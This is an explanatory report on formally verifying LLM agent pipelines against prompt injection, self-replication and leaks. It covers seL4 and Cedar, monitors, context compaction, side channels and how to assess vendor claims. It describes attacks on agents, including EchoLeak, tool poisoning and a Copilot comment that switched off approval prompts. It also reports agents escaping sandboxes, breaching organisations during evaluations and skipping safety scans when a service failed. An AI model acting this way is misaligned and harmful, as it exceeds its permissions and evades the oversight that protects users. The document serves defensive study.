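Isolation has failed in practice. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation, as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. In both incidents, agents reached systems that their developers had not meant them to reach, though neither is cited here as a case of self-replication. Anthropic has also seen Claude models escape a sandbox simply to complete a task.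 A proof about start tokens would have remained valid in any of these cases, but it would not have covered a copy started outside the system it applied to.

### What the seL4 proofs could contribute

The seL4 kernel could protect the supervisor from the agent on a single machine. A kernel is the core of an operating system. seL4 controls access to memory and devices through capabilities, which are permissions that programs cannot forge. A builder could give only the supervisor the capabilities to create agent processes and use the network, and restrict the agent to sending requests to the supervisor.

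According to the seL4 project, machine-checked proofs show that the kernel's C code behaves exactly as its specification describes, and, for some configurations, that the compiled code does too. Further proofs cover isolation. Integrity means that one program cannot modify another's data without authorisation, so it would protect the token count. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* adds authority confinement, which means that a program cannot pass on authority without explicit permission. The agent therefore could not acquire the supervisor's capabilities unless the builder's configuration allowed it.

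These proofs require, among other things, that the builder not give isolated programs write access to each other. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, they also assume that the hardware, about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors and about 1,200 lines of boot code are correct. Devices that write directly to memory, such as many network cards, could overwrite the kernel, so their drivers need verification too. The proofs do not cover timing leaks, but these would not let an agent start a copy of itself.

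The project reports no functional defects in the verified code since 2009, but it has found defects in unverified configurations, including those for multicore processors and Intel's virtualisation features. This matters because a coding agent will often need a virtual machine with ordinary Linux tools on a multicore server. A builder therefore has to check that the proofs cover the configuration in use.

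### What Cedar's proofs could contribute

Cedar, a language developed at Amazon Web Services (AWS), could express the rule for starting agents. A Cedar policy permits or forbids an action by a given user or program on a given resource. For start tokens, a builder could write:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"StartAgent", resource)
when { context.freeTokens < 1 };
```

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of Cedar in the proof assistant Lean, with proofs that the model denies any request that no policy permits and that a satisfied "forbid" policy overrides every "permit" policy. The second theorem means that a careless permission elsewhere in the policy set cannot override the token rule.

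However, Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation. If the supervisor leaves freeTokens out of a request, the rule above causes an error and no longer applies, and another policy may then permit the start. Cedar has a validator for such mistakes, and Disselkoen and colleagues proved that policies it accepts never cause type errors as long as requests have the declared form, which the supervisor has to ensure.

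The proofs are about the Lean model, not the Rust code that applications run. The developers test the two against each other daily on millions of random inputs. They found four bugs through the proofs and 21 more through this and other random testing. The testing is good evidence that the production code works, but it is weaker than a proof.

Cedar also has no memory of earlier requests, as *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) points out, so the supervisor must keep the count and supply it with each request. If two requests arrive together when one token is free, Cedar could correctly approve both, and N + 1 instances would run. The supervisor has to check the count and take the token as a single operation, and Cedar's proofs do not cover that code.

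### Agent systems that come close

AWS already uses Cedar for agents. Its Policy feature for Bedrock AgentCore, described in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), checks each tool call at a gateway between the agent and its tools. AWS states that this covers all tool traffic routed through the gateway, but an agent that can open its own network connection needs another barrier.

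No published agent system appears to combine seL4 and Cedar to limit self-replication. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes an operating system for agents and cites seL4 as a precedent for provable isolation. *Containment Verification* verifies the software around the model to prove limits on an agent's actions for every possible model output. Its method covers rules about the system's state, so it should cover the token rule, but only for starts included in the formal description.

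*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) is a monitor for coding agents with policies written in Lean. It runs each shell command in a disposable copy of the file system, observes the effects, and keeps them only if the policy allows. On two benchmarks, it stopped every attack whose actions it could trace and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. Its formal model has eleven actions, such as reading, copying and uploading, but none for starting an agent, so the token rule would require a new action and a counter. Tether also trusts the host's kernel and excludes sandbox escapes. A verified kernel could help there.

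The closest combination comes from outside AI. In *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026) built an access gate for web requests that runs on seL4 and is inspired by Cedar. They generate the gate's C code from a specification, and a single proof shows that the code makes the right decision for every policy in a deliberately simple language. The gate also counts each session's requests and resets the count after a minute. Applied to agents, this counter would limit how fast they start but not how many are running. A start-token gate would need a counter that restores a token only when a process ends, and proofs for the code that detects when it ends.

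## Threats and failures that the proofs do not cover

Even if Alice's assistant runs in a verified interpreter behind a verified monitor, and every proof about them is correct, it can still do harm for five reasons. An attacker may work entirely through permitted actions. The specification may be wrong or incomplete. The deployed system may differ from the one in the proof. The language model may plan badly or have harmful aims of its own. And Alice may approve something she has not read.

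### Harm through permitted actions

An assistant can pass on an attacker's lie without breaking any rule. Suppose an attacker emails Alice that her landlord has a new account number for rent. She asks the assistant to summarize the email, believes the summary, and pays the attacker. The assistant broke no rule because it only read her inbox and showed her an answer. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe a similar risk in which a summary repeats an instruction hidden in a document and the reader carries it out. They suggest scanning each answer for suspicious text before the user sees it. Such a scanner is a classifier, so it may catch many bad summaries but can't guarantee that it will catch them all.

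A proof can cover part of this problem. If ordinary code copies the account number from a fixed field of the email, a builder can prove that Alice sees exactly that number, together with the sender's address. The same method prevents a model from corrupting a value on its way into a permitted call. However, it works only for data with a fixed format, and it does not show that the email is true. Formal verification cannot establish whether a free-text summary is accurate, because nobody has formally defined accuracy. It also cannot establish whether Alice will find the summary persuasive.

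### Wrong or missing rules

Suppose Alice adds a calendar tool. The operator has a rule that no email to an outsider may contain her account number, but has forgotten that calendar invitations also send text to outsiders. The monitor enforces the rule perfectly, but an outsider still receives the number in an invitation.

Dongol discusses a 2025 attack that used a comment in a source file to instruct GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to switch off its approval prompts and then run a command. A rule that every command needs approval cannot stop such an attack if no other rule protects the approval setting.

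Proving a broader property can expose some omissions. To prove relative security, a builder has to list every tool whose use an attacker can see, and the proof would fail at the calendar tool. But the list may be incomplete, and the broader property may be the wrong one to prove, so a person still has to spend hours reviewing each set of rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* names translating requirements into formal rules as one of the field's open problems.

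### Tools and packages missing from the proof

A monitor can stop only the actions that pass through it. In the EchoLeak attack, an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot put the user's data into the web address of an image in its answer, and the program that displayed the answer fetched the image. Alice's mail program would have the same flaw if it loaded images in summaries. When Dongol includes the image request in the formal model, relative security fails, which is the correct result. A more complete model covers this case, but someone has to find every such effect, and developers missed some in the isolation failures of July 2026.

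Label checks also depend on what each tool declares about itself. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that predicts, before each call, what label the session would have afterwards, based on the tool's declaration of what data it adds. This is necessary for tools that read and write in a single call, because the label before the call may look harmless. If the tool returns data without a label, the system records an unknown source and determines the label only when a later check needs it.

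Tool poisoning means hiding instructions in the description a model reads to learn what a tool does. Suppose Alice installs a weather tool whose description includes an instruction to copy her outgoing mail to the tool's maker. Fixing the plan before reading any email does not help, because the planner reads the description before it writes the plan. Dongol excludes this threat from PlanTERS. A builder can review each description, store the approved text and reject later changes, and a theorem can then treat the descriptions as trusted input. However, every update needs a new review, and the review won't reveal malicious code behind an honest-looking description.

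A compromised software package can do more damage, because it may run inside the trusted part of the system. If the interpreter loads a malicious library, that library could send out Alice's mail without making a tool call. Verifying every package would take an enormous amount of work. It takes less work to run the monitor as a small separate program with few dependencies, and to use a verified kernel such as seL4 to isolate the other packages from the monitor and the network.

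### Loop counts, errors and timing

A side channel reveals information through a program's behavior, even if the program sends no secret data. Suppose Alice asks for the total of her foreign payments, and the plan fetches a public exchange-rate page once for each payment. The owner of that page can count the requests and learn how many foreign payments she made. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL does not inherently prevent such leaks. They also describe leaks through errors and timing. An error that occurs only when a secret meets some condition reveals one bit each time, and the duration of a step may depend on a secret.

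A proof can cover all of these if its definition of what the attacker observes includes message counts, errors and timing. The program usually has to change before such a proof is possible. Tallam and Miller suggest capping loops whose length depends on a secret, combining repeated requests into one, returning errors as ordinary values so that success and failure follow the same path, and padding sensitive steps to their longest possible duration.

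Combining the exchange-rate requests would have almost no downside for Alice. Padding, however, makes every run as slow as the slowest one, and nobody can give a firm upper limit for how long a remote language model takes to answer. For a mail assistant, it is probably reasonable to prove that nothing leaks through counts and errors and to state openly that the proof excludes timing.

### When a summary replaces the conversation

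Many agents use context compaction. When a conversation nears the limit on how much text the language model can take in, a model summarises the earlier messages and the agent continues from the summary. Under the label rules of FIDES or LLMbda, this summary would count as untrusted if the model had read untrusted content when writing it.

Deployed agents handle compaction summaries differently. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Both programs inserted the summary as a message from the user every time. This undermines monitors such as Progent, which write their policy from the user's latest message. The researchers had Progent write a new policy for each request because the agent then completed the second task in 41 of 60 sessions, compared with 7 of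 60 when the policy was fixed at the first request.

In one test, the user states the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice, written by an attacker, gives a different account number but contains no instructions. After the conversation is compacted into a summary, the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent. When GPT-4o wrote the policy from the summary, it permitted payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). GPT-5.5 did so in 59% of cases. Neither model permitted the payment when it wrote the policy from the user's own messages.

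The models that wrote the summaries were good at flagging injected instructions. In an earlier test, they marked the attacker's account as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. They rarely marked an account number that appeared as ordinary data, and Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries could not fully solve this. Let p_L be the probability that a system which sees only text permits a payment to the account in a genuine record, and p_A the probability for a forged record. Then

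p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

Here P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of the whole text in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of texts. If the distance is 0.1 and the system accepts 95% of genuine records, it must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the attacker imitates genuine records perfectly, the distance is zero and the system accepts both equally often.

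Fei and colleagues address this by writing the policy from different text than the agent reads. When a user's message arrives, trusted code attaches an authentication tag that nobody can compute without a secret key. At compaction, trusted code copies all the tagged messages unchanged and signs the ordered list. A gate then checks the tags, the order and the number of messages before a model writes the policy. If any check fails, the policy permits no calls. Fei and colleagues prove, on paper and under standard cryptographic assumptions, that the policy writer receives either exactly the user's messages, complete and in order, or nothing. The operator may also have the gate include the output of trusted tools. An attacker can therefore block the agent but can't influence its policy.

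They tested the gate on 40 AgentDojo episodes that contained attacks.

| Source of the policy | What the agent reads | Policies naming the attacker | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | summary, as a user message | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| Gate | summary, as a user message | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Gate | summary, as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Gate | the user's messages only | 0 | 1 | 26 |
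| Original request, no compaction | whole conversation | 1 | 2 | 27 |

The one attack that got past the gate had also succeeded without compaction. In another test, an attacker registered a tool whose description suited the agent's task. Policies written from summaries permitted this tool in 60 of 192 cases, including four in which the summary didn't mention it.

OpenAI made a simpler change on 15 October 2026, so that the Codex component that reviews the agent's actions now attributes compaction summaries to the assistant. Fei and colleagues' version of this filter worked as well as the gate within a single process, but it accepted replayed messages from files that the agent could write. Even with the gate, if Alice says "pay the account in the landlord's notice", the account number must come from the notice, and the system can't tell a good forgery from a real notice until it can authenticate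 the sender.

### When "unverified" gets lost

Suppose Bob's assistant claims that Alice has agreed to share her calendar. Alice's assistant saves this in its notes file as an unconfirmed claim, and a later summary shortens it to "calendar sharing approved". A language model that checks actions reads the summary and allows the assistant to share the calendar. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) calls this verification-status laundering. This can happen without an attacker, because ordinary summarising can remove the label "unconfirmed".

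Hu wrote 40 requests that are acceptable only with verified authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard, and 16 harmless ones, then tested eleven language models as monitors. In one version of each request, a note said that another agent had asserted authorisation and labelled the claim as unverified. In another version, the note said only that the action was authorised. With the second note, approval of the risky requests rose from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B. Some monitors ignored the "unverified" label, and Mistral-7B approved everything in both versions.

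Hu then passed the marked notes through a summariser and a memory component before three monitors read them. Approval of risky requests rose from at most 5% to between 57% and 81%. A better summariser kept the warning's wording in 98% of cases, but the two monitors tested with it still approved 43% and 48% of the risky requests. The summaries often moved the warning away from the claim it belonged to. Telling monitors to reject unverified authorisation removed the effect in two models, increased it in another, and made Llama-3.1-8B reject many legitimate requests.

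Most of these monitors were small, so stronger models may do better. Hu recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to the claim, but did not build such a system. Integrity labels already work this way, so a verified pipeline can close this gap with the usual overhead of label tracking, provided that ordinary code reads the label and makes the decision.

### After a refused call or a failed check

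When a monitor refuses a call, the agent often tries again. In tests of *LEANGUARD* (2026), a set of guardrails verified in Lean, a small model made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 distinct actions. When refusals included an explanation of what was missing, agents met the requirement more often, but the share of denied actions they went on to complete rose only from 5.5% to 9.1%.

Repeated attempts are harmless if the monitor keeps returning the same answer and the labels persist. The labels do not persist in CaMeL's retry loop, which starts each attempt with clean ones. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) adds that rejected output can influence later attempts if it stays in the context. Its remedy is to rebuild the context from the original task, verified claims and a structured record of the rejection.

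An agent may also drop a protection when the service that provides it fails. Suppose Alice's assistant must scan attachments for account numbers before sending them, but the scanner is down, so it sends a file unscanned. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied such cases with seven language models and twelve tasks that involved editing files, uploading them or querying databases. Of the 249 runs with faults in the protective service, 41 lost a protection after the fault, compared with 9 of the 247 runs with faults at random points. The agents still completed the task in 39 of these 50 runs, so a test that measured only task success would have missed most of the failures.

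The required protection was missing even in 33.5% of the runs without faults, because some models skipped the check from the start. In another experiment, agents went ahead in 68 runs after a tool had given them authentic evidence that the protection had failed.

Ma and colleagues' defence, ARGUS, attaches each requirement to the effect it protects and not to a particular sequence of tools. For uploads, the rule is roughly

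upload of file f to destination d ⟹ a successful scan covers the current contents of f and the destination d.

Switching upload tools does not remove the scan requirement, and changing the file invalidates the earlier scan. ARGUS tries a proposed recovery plan on copies of the files, then checks the requirements again just before each real effect. In 864 runs, all 97 losses of protection occurred without this enforcement. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with blocking and recovery guidance.

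The evidence for ARGUS comes from tests rather than a proof. But the rule is a safety property, so a verified monitor could enforce it. Someone would have to write such a rule for every protected effect, route all of those effects through the monitor, and prevent the file from changing between the check and the upload.

### The model's own errors and aims

Suppose Alice asks the assistant to send a report to Sam, and the planner picks the wrong Sam. No untrusted text influenced the choice, so neither the labels nor relative security reveals the mistake. CaMeLoT can check a plan against written rules, but no rule records which Sam Alice meant, so the assistant has to ask her.

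A model could also have harmful aims that need no injection, for example because someone tampered with its training. Relative integrity accepts an agent that pays Mallory as well as Bob whatever the invoice contains, since nothing the attacker writes changes its behaviour. Dongol defines a stronger property, reachable relative integrity, which rejects this agent:

for every run τ of O, there is a run ρ of V with Log(ρ) = Log(τ).

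The two runs must again start from matching states. The reference agent never pays twice, so none of its runs match a run in which the agent does. The drawback is that the reference must describe everything the agent may do, and even a harmless departure from it counts as a violation.

Some guarantees, such as the limit on start tokens and LLMbda's confidentiality theorem, hold whatever the model's aims are. The theorem does so because it covers every program the model might write. But no available method can prove that a large language model has no harmful aims, and a model with such aims can mislead Alice in a summary.

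### Approval without reading

People who see too many security prompts approve them by reflex, a habit Tallam and Miller call prompt fatigue. For example, after approving twenty messages before lunch, Alice might approve a twenty-first that contains her account number, even though the monitor asks her to approve the exact text.

A proof can establish that the text on Alice's screen is exactly what the assistant will send, but not that she reads it. Tallam and Miller propose asking for confirmation less often, with none for reading openly available data, a light one for changes within the user's own files, and strong authentication for payments, outgoing email and other irreversible actions. This proposal is untested, and it weakens protection for the actions that no longer need approval. A better screen would also help. In the rent example, ordinary code could warn Alice that the account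 in the payment differs from the one she gave earlier, and a builder could prove that the warning always appears.

### The argument that injection may never go away

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack based on false context without also blocking some legitimate requests. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its context. Suppose an email asks Alice's assistant to pay a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The request is legitimate only if the department head really approved the refund, but even if the claim is false, the email contains no hidden instruction to detect.

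Their argument has these steps:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts about the world, such as whether the approval exists.
2. The agent can verify some claims about those facts but not others.
3. An attacker can make unverified claims that look exactly like those in a genuine request.
4. The agent's decision depends only on what it observes, so it acts with the same probability p in both cases.
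5. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − p.

In symbols, let w⁺ be a situation in which action a is appropriate and w⁻ one in which an attacker has faked the context. Let O(w) be what the agent observes, and π(o, a) the probability that it takes action a after observing o. Then

O(w⁺) = O(w⁻) ⟹ π(O(w⁻), a) + [1 − π(O(w⁺), a)] = 1.

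At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of one half or more. This proof is correct, but the word "always" in the title also assumes that such pairs of situations will keep occurring. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that attackers can invent an unlimited range of contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them. They acknowledge that the theorem does not establish this for every deployment. If a trusted source correctly tells the agent whether the department head approved the refund, the two situations look different and the theorem no longer applies to them.

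Their experiments show that current models are bad at judging claims of authorisation. They wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause, which in one version falsely claimed authorisation. Two injection detectors did about as well as guessing at telling the versions apart. In another test, a language model revised its emails after each failed attempt, and got an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised message in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. But this test had no monitor between the assistant and its email tool, so it is weak evidence about verified pipelines.

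In a test more relevant to builders, there was no attacker, but a colleague's message combined an authorised request with an unauthorised one that involved writing to an outsider. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. A monitor could have enforced the approval rule every time.

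### Does the argument apply to verified pipelines?

The theorem also applies to a monitor, because a monitor is a policy. Once Alice's assistant has read an email, a fence sets p to zero for every withdrawn tool, so neither an attack nor a genuine request in the email can use those tools. The theorem is compatible with a proof of safety, and it describes the genuine requests that are blocked when a task depends on claims nobody can check. It is a stronger objection to the claim that a filter or a specially trained model will stop these attacks and still let every genuine request through.

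Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object to strict isolation for this reason, since an isolated agent would also ignore a real approval. In *SPILLWAY* (2026), for example, a strict check blocks the agent from sending a report to an address in the meeting notes, even though the user asked for that. A language model then reviews the blocked calls to recover such tasks. When the researchers switched off the component that removes suspicious text, this reviewer approved a transfer to the attacker's account for the request "pay the bill". Using judgement to recover lost tasks brought back some of the risk, as expected from the theorem.

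Builders of verified pipelines can reply that the agent should observe more. Fei and colleagues find a similar limit for forged records and conclude that only authenticating the source can overcome it. If the department head signs approvals, ordinary code can tell a genuine one from a forgery. Each such channel takes work to set up and covers only one kind of claim. But the monitor only has to protect a fixed list of tools, not judge every false claim an attacker might invent. Alice's assistant has only a few tools that can do serious harm.

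Dongol instead replies that an attack that works equally well on the reference agent reveals a weakness in the plan, which should be fixed there. If Alice's plan pays a refund to anyone who claims to have approval, relative integrity can hold even when the money goes to a fraudster. This reply is consistent, but it leaves the practical problem to whoever writes the plan. For refunds, the plan should require a signed approval or a confirmation from Alice. Where neither is practical, the assistant should not have the payment tool.

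## Judging a claim that a pipeline is verified

Suppose a vendor offers Alice's employer a mail assistant with this claim: "Formally verified against prompt injection. No email can make the assistant leak your data. The proof is machine-checked, and all 600 attacks in our tests failed." The product has the same five tools as Alice's assistant. Its monitor is a fence that withdraws Fetch and Send when the assistant reads an email and restores them in the next session.

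An assessor can check such a claim in eight steps:

1. Read the theorem.
2. List its assumptions.
3. Match each assumption to a component of the deployed system.
4. Find the trusted computing base.
5. Check whether the proof covers the running code or only a model of it.
6. Test what the proof assumed.
7. Measure how many tasks the assistant completes.
8. Repeat the assessment when a tool or permission changes.

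### What the theorem says

The vendor's theorem is Dongol's fence theorem, applied to this monitor. It is narrower than "no email can make the assistant leak your data", because it does not rule out leaks through the plan itself or through the timing of messages. It also covers only injected calls to withdrawn tools. The vendor's fence leaves Notes available, so the theorem does not cover an email that makes the assistant write to its notes file.

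The assessor should also check which attacks "secure" covers. Dongol marks some example agents as secure against every attack in the threat model and others as secure only against the attacks in the example. In one example, the monitor lets the agent fetch only a newsletter's address, and Dongol proves the agent secure against two specific emails. A different email could make the agent request the newsletter if a secret is 0 and the attacker's page otherwise. The monitor would deny a request for the attacker's page, so an attacker who can see whether a request went out would learn whether the secret is 0.

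A machine-checked proof is worth having because written proofs contain mistakes. A proof assistant would have rejected the faulty step in Zha and Wang's proof and Progent's false guarantee. But it would also accept a correct proof of an unhelpful theorem, so a person still has to read the definitions.

The assessor should ask for the proof files and run them. Isabelle and Lean both let an author leave a step unproved by writing the placeholder `sorry`, and Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. If the vendor used a model checker instead, the assessor should ask how large the checked system was. Louck's check of agent memory, for example, covered only three slots.

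### Matching the assumptions to components

Dongol lists seven assumptions that a deployment must satisfy. The table applies them to the vendor's product.

| Assumption | Component to inspect | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution: the model cannot skip or change steps of the plan | plan interpreter | holds |
| Complete mediation: every request goes through the monitor, one at a time | tool gateway | uncertain, because the gateway accepts parallel calls |
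| Mediated reads: untrusted content reaches the model only after the monitor allows the read | mail reader | holds |
| Silent denials: the attacker cannot see a refused request | error handling | holds |
| Limited observation: internal steps have no effect that the attacker can see | summary window | fails, because it loads images from the web |
| Fresh sessions: a new session removes everything the model retains from untrusted content | session manager | fails, because the notes file loads automatically |
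| Trusted channels: the attacker cannot write to trusted inputs | account lookup, user's request | holds |

The notes file alone is enough to refute the vendor's claim, because it means that the theorem, though still true, does not apply to this product. An email can make the assistant save an instruction in the file, and the program loads that instruction into the next session, when Fetch and Send are available again. If the model obeys, it can send out Alice's account number through a call that the monitor permits.

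The vendor might respond by adding a filter that removes instructions from emails. Dongol's framework allows for such a filter, but the proof then assumes that the filtered text contains nothing the model will obey. An interface that passes on only values in a fixed format can justify this assumption. If the filter is itself a language model, it can't justify the assumption, and the assessor would have to test the filter too.

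### The trusted computing base and the running code

The product's trusted computing base includes the interpreter, the monitor, the list of withdrawn tools and the code that decides which sources are trusted. It also includes the operating system and every library that runs in the same process as the monitor.

Assessors should look especially closely at how a pipeline assigns source labels. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) found that every system they surveyed left this under-specified. For example, if Alice pastes a stranger's text into her own request, most systems treat it as trusted. They also report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. The safe default is "untrusted", so an assessor should check how the pipeline treats unlabelled data.

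A claim that a pipeline is verified also depends on whether the theorem is about the program that runs. The vendor proved a theorem about an Isabelle description of the monitor but ships a monitor written in Python. Dongol's own proofs are also about a model. CaMeLoT's results apply to a plan only if its code correctly translates the plan into a state machine.

LLMbda comes closer, because Garby and colleagues run their agents on the verified interpreter itself. The interpreter's call to the language model relies on a Lean feature that replaces a constant in the proof with unverified code at run time, so an assessor should search for every use of that feature.

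A vendor can prove that its code matches a separate formal model, as seL4's developers did, or test the match by comparing the two on millions of random inputs, as Cedar's developers do. The mail assistant's vendor has done neither, so it can accurately say that it verified the monitor's design, but not that the assistant is formally verified.

### Testing what the proof assumed

The theorem is supposed to hold whatever the model outputs, so the assessor can replace the model with a short script that requests forbidden calls directly, without having to find an email that fools the model. To test complete mediation, the script asks to read an email and makes a Send call at the same time. If the message goes out after the email has entered the context, the gateway has let through a call it should have blocked.

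Dongol's method for disproving relative security also gives a practical test, which needs two secrets, one attacker input and an observation that distinguishes the two runs. The assessor sets up two copies of the assistant that differ only in Alice's account number, gives both the same email and records all network traffic. The plan only summarises the email, so any difference in what reaches the attacker is a leak. The test has to continue into a second session, or it will miss any leak that involves the notes file.

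A test like this can refute an assumption but can't prove one. Readers can also check that the verification itself can fail. The developers of OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, pair many of their model-checked claims with a deliberately faulty model, in which the checker should find a violation.

### Reporting security together with completed tasks

A monitor that denies every call would pass all these security tests but make the assistant useless. A security result therefore means little without the share of tasks the agent completed under the same settings.

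Security policies can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Garby and colleagues cite results for TypeGuard, a system that uses Haskell's type checker to control what an agent's programs may do. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 of the 21 with its policies. Task completion also needs measuring during attacks. Randori with GPT-5.2 completed 75% of its banking runs without attacks and 65% with them, although nearly all the attacks failed.

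An average can hide a complete failure on one kind of task. Suppose the mail vendor reports that the assistant completed 46 of 50 tasks, or 92%. If all 46 were summaries and the other four were replies to emails, the fence blocked every reply.

### What attack counts can show

The attacks on Randori succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, a rate of 0.15%. If the runs were independent samples of the attacks that the agent will face, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.02% to 0.56%.

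A test with no successes also leaves some uncertainty. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound, at 95% confidence, of

p ≈ 3/n.

For the vendor's 600 failed attacks, the bound is 0.5%. But if the vendor wrote only 20 different emails and tried each one 30 times, the real sample size is closer to 20 than to 600, because repeating an email provides little evidence of how the assistant would handle a new one. With a sample size of 20, the bound rises to about 15%.

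The runs on Randori have the same problem. They cover 144 combinations of a task and an attack, each tried three times on three models, and both successful attacks came from one combination. Counting combinations instead of runs gives one failed defence in 144, with an upper limit of about 3.8% on the failure rate. Even the combinations are not fully independent, because they reuse 16 tasks and nine attacks. Garby and colleagues allow for the repeated runs in their intervals. For 141 successful defences in the harder group, which covered 47 combinations, they give a lower limit of 92.4% on the success rate, while the 3/n rule applied to all 141 runs would give 97.9%.

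Attackers also do not choose attacks at random. In the combination that failed, the agent with GPT-5.2 paid the attacker in two of three attempts. An attacker who discovered this combination would keep using it, which would make 0.15% a very poor estimate of the risk.

Even without such a discovery, attackers can try again. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for attacks on coding agents that used Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. The attack success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. Some targets were probably much harder to attack than others, so the single-attempt rate was a poor guide to the success rate after ten or a hundred attempts.

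Two more checks can reveal that a good result means little. The first is how many attacks succeed with the defence switched off. In Narisetty and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo's office tasks, no attacks succeeded even against the unprotected agent, so the absence of successful attacks with the defence on was no evidence that it worked. The second is how many of the planned runs finished. In the easier group of attacks, CaMeL, running GPT-5.2 with its checks on, resisted all 97 attacks that Garby and colleagues counted, but they had planned 291 runs.

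### When the attacker knows the defence

Adaptive evaluation tests a defence against attackers who know how it works and adjust to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve defences this way, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. Most of the twelve were designed to make the model resist attacks or to detect malicious text, so the result does not show that a deterministic monitor would fail similarly.

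Narisetty and colleagues tested one such monitor, Progent, in June 2026. Attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent, 4.2% with it, and 2.6% when the attack was adapted to it. Under attack, agents completed 45.2% of tasks without Progent, 27.1% with it, and 25.8% when the attack was adaptive. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that the adaptive attack may have been weak, because it did worse than the ordinary one. They used one small model and one kind of adaptive attack, their paper is not peer-reviewed, and their company sells security tools for agents. The result is encouraging but does not establish that Progent would withstand a stronger attacker.

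Adaptive testers of a verified monitor should spend most of their time on what the theorem leaves out. If its assumptions hold, no rewording of an email can make a withdrawn tool available. Testers are more likely to find a source with the wrong label, a channel outside the monitor or a harmful use of a permitted tool.

### Repeating the assessment after a change

Suppose the vendor fixes the notes file and then adds a calendar. The program now has to treat invitations from outsiders as untrusted, and the fence has to withdraw the tool that sends invitations. The old proof files will still pass even if the vendor makes neither change. Removing a tool also requires a new assessment because relative security can fail after a restriction.

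Replacing the language model leaves the proof intact, but the vendor has to measure completed tasks and attack success again.

A simpler rule can show which changes need urgent attention. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advise against combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders in one agent. Alice's assistant has all three, which is why it needs the fence.

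After repairing these faults and connecting the proof to the running code, the vendor could make a more modest and less attractive claim that a buyer could check: "An instruction in an email cannot make the assistant use a withdrawn tool in the session in which it reads the email. The assistant can summarise emails but cannot answer them in the same session."

### Verified designs in products

Some of these designs are now available to developers. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced the release of FIDES in Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's documentation, the release is based on Costa and colleagues' paper, but an assessor would still have to compare the released code with the agent loop in their theorem. The release also does not show that any particular end-user product has FIDES switched on.

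Developers can also use Cedar policies through AWS's Bedrock AgentCore, but Cedar's proofs do not establish that a customer's rules are right.

OpenClaw is an assistant that people use directly. Its *Formal verification (security models)* describes TLA+ models that its developers use to check authorisation, session isolation and tool access, among other things. The checks cover finite models under stated assumptions. The developers warn that the checks do not prove OpenClaw secure in every respect or verify its full TypeScript code.
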